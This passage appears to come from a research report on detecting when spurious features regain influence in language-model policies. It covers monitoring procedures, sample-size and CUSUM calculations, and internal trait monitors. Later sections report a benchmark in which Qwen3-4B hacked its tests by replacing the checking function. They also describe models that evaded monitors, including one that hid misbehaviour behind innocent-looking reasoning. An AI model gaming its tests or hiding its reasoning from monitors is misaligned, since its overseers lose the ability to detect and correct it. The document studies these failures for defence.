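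The model therefore represented a feature's association with low reward but did not reliably avoid the feature until further training made it do so. The example is imperfect because the model learned the association from documents rather than from its own rewards. The questions were also designed to draw out admissions, so they could have overcome a moderate tendency to avoid making them.

The broad task in the durability study is another case of generalization. A model trained only on flawed code suggested expired medication to a bored user. OpenAI found internal features for a "misaligned persona" that distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones. This would be consistent with flawed code and harmful advice sharing a representation.

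### What transfers to an unused feature

Training has weighted the policy strongly against a suppressed behaviour, which was often common beforehand. An unused feature, by contrast, may never have affected any choice, so further training would have to create its influence rather than restore it.

Representations of spurious features probably persist, as those of the deleted grammar rules did. Random drift eroded the representation of those rules, and the erosion didn't depend on continued suppression. Drift should act similarly on a feature that training neither uses nor opposes, so the network could keep such a feature for a long time, provided it represented the feature in the first place.

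Relearning times for suppressed behaviours can't be used to predict how quickly an unused feature will gain influence. An unused feature could gain influence faster, because there is no suppression to undo. But the upper-level grammar rules came back quickly because the network had already learned how to use them, and it may never have learned to use a feature that has never influenced an action.

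A suppressed behaviour or an unused feature can re-enter a policy only if training favours it or something associated with it. New examples of a suppressed behaviour can bring it back. An unused feature can enter through preference data in which preferred responses have more of it, as in Moya and colleagues' theory. The return of hint-following after unrelated training is weaker evidence about unused features, because a model that has never been influenced by a meaningless tag has no earlier habit to return to.

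PEARL's advantage doesn't transfer directly, because the method needs recorded examples of the bad behaviour and an unused feature hasn't caused any. Generalization is more relevant because it doesn't require the feature to have had any earlier influence, only that the network associate it with something that training rewards or penalizes. Such an association is plausible for film recommendations but less so for an arbitrary notebook header.

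None of these experiments began with a spurious feature that had a measured negative correlation with reward and a causal weight near zero. Researchers could test this case directly with Yang and colleagues' notebook header, by taking the policy that saw the header only on maths problems and training it further on data in which the header accompanies useful Python calls. They could then count the training steps until the header changes behaviour, and do the same for an otherwise identical policy that had never seen the header. If both policies take equally long, the header's history of low reward makes no difference to how quickly it enters the policy.

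## Detecting re-entry at deployment

Developers need to remeasure a feature's causal weight whenever the policy or its inputs change. No published system appears to do this for features that correlate with low reward. The procedure below combines parts that researchers and companies have tried separately, but the combination is untested.

### A monitoring procedure

1. Build the watch list. Include each feature that correlates with low reward, overall or among responses to the same prompt, if the whole confidence interval for its causal weight lies below a chosen threshold.
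2. Store a baseline for each feature: its frequency, reward correlation and causal weight, with their intervals. Save the policy version, the prompts, the strength of the intervention and any SAE or judge model too, because a change in one of these can look like a change in the policy.
3. Measure the noise by testing the unchanged policy twice and by intervening with random directions of the same size.
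4. Choose the signals. Frequency is cheap enough to record on all traffic, while causal weight needs a sample of recent prompts.
5. Set the alarm thresholds in advance, according to how many false alarms the developers can afford to investigate.
6. Retest the whole list after any change to the policy, the reward or the source of inputs, and retest on a schedule in between.
7. After an alarm, repeat the measurement on fresh prompts. If the result holds, find out whether the inputs or the policy changed.

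Some deployed systems do parts of this. *MOSS* (2026) describes a production monitor for search and recommendation. After every run, the monitor adds a record to a history file and compares the new scores with baselines over two time windows. Each record includes the judge model's name because a provider can replace the model behind an interface without notice.

Google Cloud describes how Google's engineers track the distribution of a model's input features and the features' importance scores. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* covers similar monitoring on Amazon's machine-learning service, although Amazon closed its Model Monitor to new customers in July 2026. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) draws on more than two years of production use. Importance scores are the nearest deployed equivalent to causal weight, but they estimate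 how much a feature contributes to a prediction, which Nadaf's patching tests showed can be a poor guide to its causal effect.

### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Needs labels? | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature frequency | No | Low | Doesn't show whether the policy uses the feature |
| Reward correlation | Yes | Depends on the labels | Labels may come late or never, and correlation doesn't show use |
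| Causal weight | No | Extra runs for every feature | Covers only the prompts and interventions in the test |
| Behavioural drift | Usually needs a judge | Moderate | May appear only after a large internal change |

A feature's influence can change while its activity stays almost the same. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Some SAE features were each active when a particular name was the recipient. When Munigety reworded the sentences, these features remained strongly active and still identified the recipient perfectly. But ablating one now reduced the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.42 logits (units of log-odds), down from 0.89. For one name, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. These features lost influence, but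 a feature could presumably also gain influence without any change in how often it is active.

Reward correlation is often unavailable after deployment. According to Google Cloud, the true outcome in fraud detection and lending can arrive days, weeks or months after the prediction. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that developers commonly track shifts in the input data instead, but can't tell from a shift alone how it affects the model.

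Behaviour can also be a late signal. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers, and then tested whether the model would decline resources or powers it didn't need. The table shows the change in how often it declined, relative to a model trained only on correct advice.

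| Harmful share of training data | With reasoning before the answer | With reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A behavioural test with reasoning on would have missed the change until harmful answers made up about 90% of the data. Readings of the model's internal activations rose steadily with the harmful share, but Kaplan took them with reasoning off, so they don't establish that an internal monitor would have given an early warning while the model was reasoning. The experiment shows that developers should test with reasoning both on and off, and record the reasoning setting with each baseline.

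A signal that takes little compute can be used to choose where to run the causal test. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for foundation models that work on tabular data. One signal detects a shift, another estimates whether the shift does harm, and the system raises an alarm only if both are high. The second signal can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a case that the first one missed. A feature that gains influence without becoming more frequent would therefore go unnoticed, so scheduled causal tests are still necessary.

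### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the developers run the policy on each prompt with and without a feature, and count the prompts on which its most probable action changes. At baseline the action changes on 1% of prompts, and they want to notice a rise to 3%. They choose a one-sided test, which looks only for increases, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size). With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.03, the number of prompts is:

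n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 236

This formula uses a normal approximation. NIST's *Sample sizes required* notes that the count follows a binomial distribution, and the difference matters when the expected count is two or three. With 236 prompts, an alarm at five changed actions has a false-alarm rate of about 9%. An alarm at six lowers the rate to about 3%, but power falls to 71%. With about 262 prompts, an alarm at six comes very close to the intended 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

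If the watch list has 1,000 features and none has changed, a 5% test gives about 50 false alarms a round. Dividing the 5% by 1,000 keeps the chance of even one false alarm in a round at 5% or less. The multiplier then rises from 1.645 to 3.89, and each feature needs about 700 prompts, or a little over 900 by an exact calculation. At 700 prompts each, the 1,000 features need about 700,000 runs with an intervention, plus 700 ordinary runs that all the features can share.

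Testing in two stages would take fewer runs, about 260,000 by the same approximation. The developers could test every feature on 236 prompts, then retest the roughly 50 flagged features on about 510 fresh prompts each, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. However, a real rise to 3% must trigger an alarm in both tests, so the chance of detecting it falls to 64%.

### A cumulative-sum test

Testing in separate rounds discards information, because two slightly high results in a row don't add up to an alarm. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total. In the form given in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026), the total starts at zero and changes with each new measurement δₜ:

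Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + δₜ − κ)

The allowance κ is larger than the typical measurement when nothing has changed, so the total usually stays near zero. After a change, the total tends to climb, and the test raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long period without change from delaying a later alarm.

If the developers know the rate of changed actions before and after it rises, the best amount to add for each action is the log of the likelihood ratio. For a rise from 1% to 3%, each changed action adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10, and each unchanged one subtracts 0.02. Among tests with the same average time between false alarms, this version has the smallest worst-case average detection delay as that time becomes very long.

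With h = 5, an alarm requires at least five changed actions fairly close together. False alarms occur about once every 25,000 prompts, and the test takes about 350 prompts on average to detect a rise to 3%. Repeated rounds of 262 prompts would give a false alarm about every 5,000 prompts. To monitor 1,000 features with the same overall number of false alarms as one feature, the developers would raise h by ln(1,000), or about 6.9. The average delay for each feature would then grow to about 870 prompts.

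These figures assume that the prompts are independent and the baseline is stable. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that testing for changes conditional on earlier interactions may be more relevant for language models, since successive interactions depend on one another. The baseline can also be wrong from the start. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), quality began to decline at the first turn of a conversation, before any reference period could establish a normal level.

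The same study tuned alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM rule detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations in one model and 1 of 18 in the other within 33 turns. A simple threshold on a label-free signal detected 11 and 16 of 18, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 non-drifting conversations. Developers should therefore set thresholds separately for each policy.

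### Monitoring internal features

Monitoring features inside a network is already practical. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) mentions a production system that uses probes on SAE features to flag personal data as a model writes. Other monitors track broad traits, such as malice, during training. Persona vectors, for example, are directions in a model's activations that distinguish responses showing a trait from those that don't.

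Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extend this idea to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To find a trait's direction d, they average the model's activations under instructions that embody the trait, subtract the average under instructions that contradict it, and scale the result to length 1. At each training checkpoint they run 115 neutral prompts and calculate:

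shift in trait = (average activation now − average activation before training) · d

A separate predictor for each model then estimates the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts. The researchers trained these predictors on four datasets and tested them on three others. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints (1.8%) at which more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the rest. A single persona vector missed 3.7% but wrongly flagged 25.5%. A small SAE with 256 features missed at least 31.8%.

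The monitor gave little advance warning. In four of the 24 training runs that became misaligned, it raised an alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% line. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier signal in GPT-4o. One SAE feature, which the paper calls the "toxic persona", became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

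The two results are compatible. Nghiem and colleagues followed individual runs over time, while Wang and colleagues compared finished models trained on different data mixtures. If a feature rises at 5% bad data, training has moved the model in a bad direction, but misaligned behaviour might never follow if the share stays at 5%.

The toxic persona feature also resembles an inactive feature that would affect the policy's output if it became active. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers even before any harmful fine-tuning. Developers could therefore steer with each feature on the watch list and test those with the largest effects most often.

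Internal monitors need recalibration as well. When Nghiem and colleagues applied predictors from smaller models to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the version that had worked best missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating it on that model's own training runs cut the miss rate to 16.4%. A monitor calibrated on a well-behaved starting model also failed when training began from a misaligned one, and recalibration didn't make it comparably reliable.

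### Detecting unfamiliar inputs without labels

Because re-entry can come from new inputs alone, it helps to know when inputs become unfamiliar. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, compute an "energy score" from an SAE:

energy = (reconstruction error / typical error) + Σ zᵢ ln[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]

Here zᵢ is how active feature i is on the input, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it was active. Rare features count for more. A feature active on 0.1% of training examples has a multiplier of 6.9, and one active on 10% has a multiplier of 2.2. In a small model trained on clean children's stories, putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features.

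The score responds to unusual combinations of features that nobody has named in advance, but it doesn't show that the policy's actions depend on them. Other methods try to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews several, including one that trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops a sequential test that looks for an excessive rise in a model's expected loss while controlling false alarms. These methods could detect the damage from a re-entered feature, but developers would still have to identify the feature that caused it.

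### Responding to an alarm

If an alarm recurs in a retest on fresh prompts, the developers can use both old and recent prompts to compare the current policy with the version that produced the baseline.

| Where the feature now changes behaviour | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions, but only on recent prompts | New inputs revealed an existing dependence | Remove or rewrite the feature in the input, or restrict the affected use |
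| The current version only, on old and recent prompts | Further training created the dependence | Return to the earlier version and examine the new training data |
| The current version only, on recent prompts only | Training and new inputs both contributed | Return to the earlier version and add the recent prompts to the test set |

A change in frequency may also have a simple cause, such as a logging update that adds a deprecation warning to every task. Leest and colleagues separate faults in the data pipeline from real changes in the population by reproducing each on earlier data with known labels. They can then estimate how much repairing the fault would help. The coding assistant's developers could insert the new warnings into old tasks and check whether the assistant completes fewer of them.

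A longer-term fix usually requires training. Tie training becomes useful once the feature has gained causal weight. Developers can also use the monitor during training to penalize or discard the responses it flags.

### Penalties and screening in Qwen3-4B

A benchmark on the language model Qwen3-4B compares these two options. The researchers trained the model with GRPO on programming problems and left a loophole that let it replace the function that tested its code with one that always passed. Before training, the model used or attempted this hack in 0.09% of responses, which is about one every four training steps at 256 responses per step. Even so, the hack became dominant after 80 to 100 steps in every run without a countermeasure, and the trained model used it on 79% of test problems.

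With a penalty, each flagged response lost as much reward as a correct answer earned. With screening, flagged responses had no effect on the update. Each combination of monitor and intervention was run three times.

When the monitor identified every hack correctly, hacking stayed near 0% with the penalty and reached 0.9% with screening. Both models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. The penalty trains the policy against responses the monitor flags, whereas screening only avoids reinforcing them. Screening removed the successful hacks but did not discourage related behaviour, and responses that redefined the test function while also solving the problem became more common.

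Less accurate monitors widened the difference between penalties and screening. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, was right about half the time during training, although it caught roughly 85–95% of hacks. Penalties based on its judgements still gave protection, but hacking took over in two of three screening runs. Across all the imperfect monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. At the same monitor accuracy, however, penalties reduced programming performance slightly more than screening did, probably because they also punished responses that weren't hacks.

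The penalty run that failed shows how a monitor can be fairly accurate and still leave hacking profitable. Responses earned 0.5 for correct formatting and 3 for passing the tests. If the monitor caught 90% of hacks, the average reward for a hack was:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Most wrong answers earned only 0.5, so training still favoured hacking over an honest failure. If the monitor rarely flagged honest answers, the penalty would have had to exceed 3/0.9, or about 3.3, to reverse this. A larger penalty would also do more damage when the monitor was wrong.

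### When training uses the monitor's signal

Once training uses a monitor's output, a low reading becomes weaker evidence that the problem has gone. If the reward is R, the monitor's output is M and the size of the penalty is λ, the push on the weight of feature φ is:

Cov(φ, R − λM) = Cov(φ, R) − λCov(φ, M)

The second term discourages hacking, because hacks raise M. It also favours anything that lowers M without stopping the hack. For example, if the judge misses more hacks in long responses, the term pushes the policy towards writing longer ones. M can then fall either because hacking has stopped or because it has become harder to detect.

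The Qwen benchmark contains some signs that policies learned to evade their monitors, though hacking took over in too few runs to establish this. In those runs, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training, while in the other runs it fell slightly or rose. In one run the responses became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. Kaplan cites a clearer case, in which researchers penalized a model whenever another model found misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The penalized model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent.

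Training on a signal can also change the causal weight it was meant to measure, as may have happened when Yeung and Ramaswamy trained their model to increase a probe's score. Developers can reduce the problem by using one monitor for training and another for measurement. The measurement monitor should rely on different evidence, such as interventions on the policy or human review of a random sample. Its readings should not affect the reward, and it will also gradually become less reliable if developers repeatedly choose checkpoints by its score.

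### Features that nobody has named

A watch list can contain only features someone has identified. Model diffing, which compares a model's internal features before and after training, can extend the list. Wang and colleagues started with 2.1 million SAE features, selected 1,000 whose activity had risen on prompts that revealed misalignment, and used steering to find the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones still ranked in the top 100.

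The researchers acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, a model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. They don't know how well the steering step would work without an evaluation for the behaviour. A spurious feature that affects one action in a particular kind of codebase would be much harder to find.

Model diffing may also miss smaller changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning can cause. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), diffing can also exaggerate differences, because features that appear to exist in only one of two models can be partly a product of how the crosscoder was trained. A newly discovered feature therefore needs its own baseline and causal test before an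 alarm about it is very informative.
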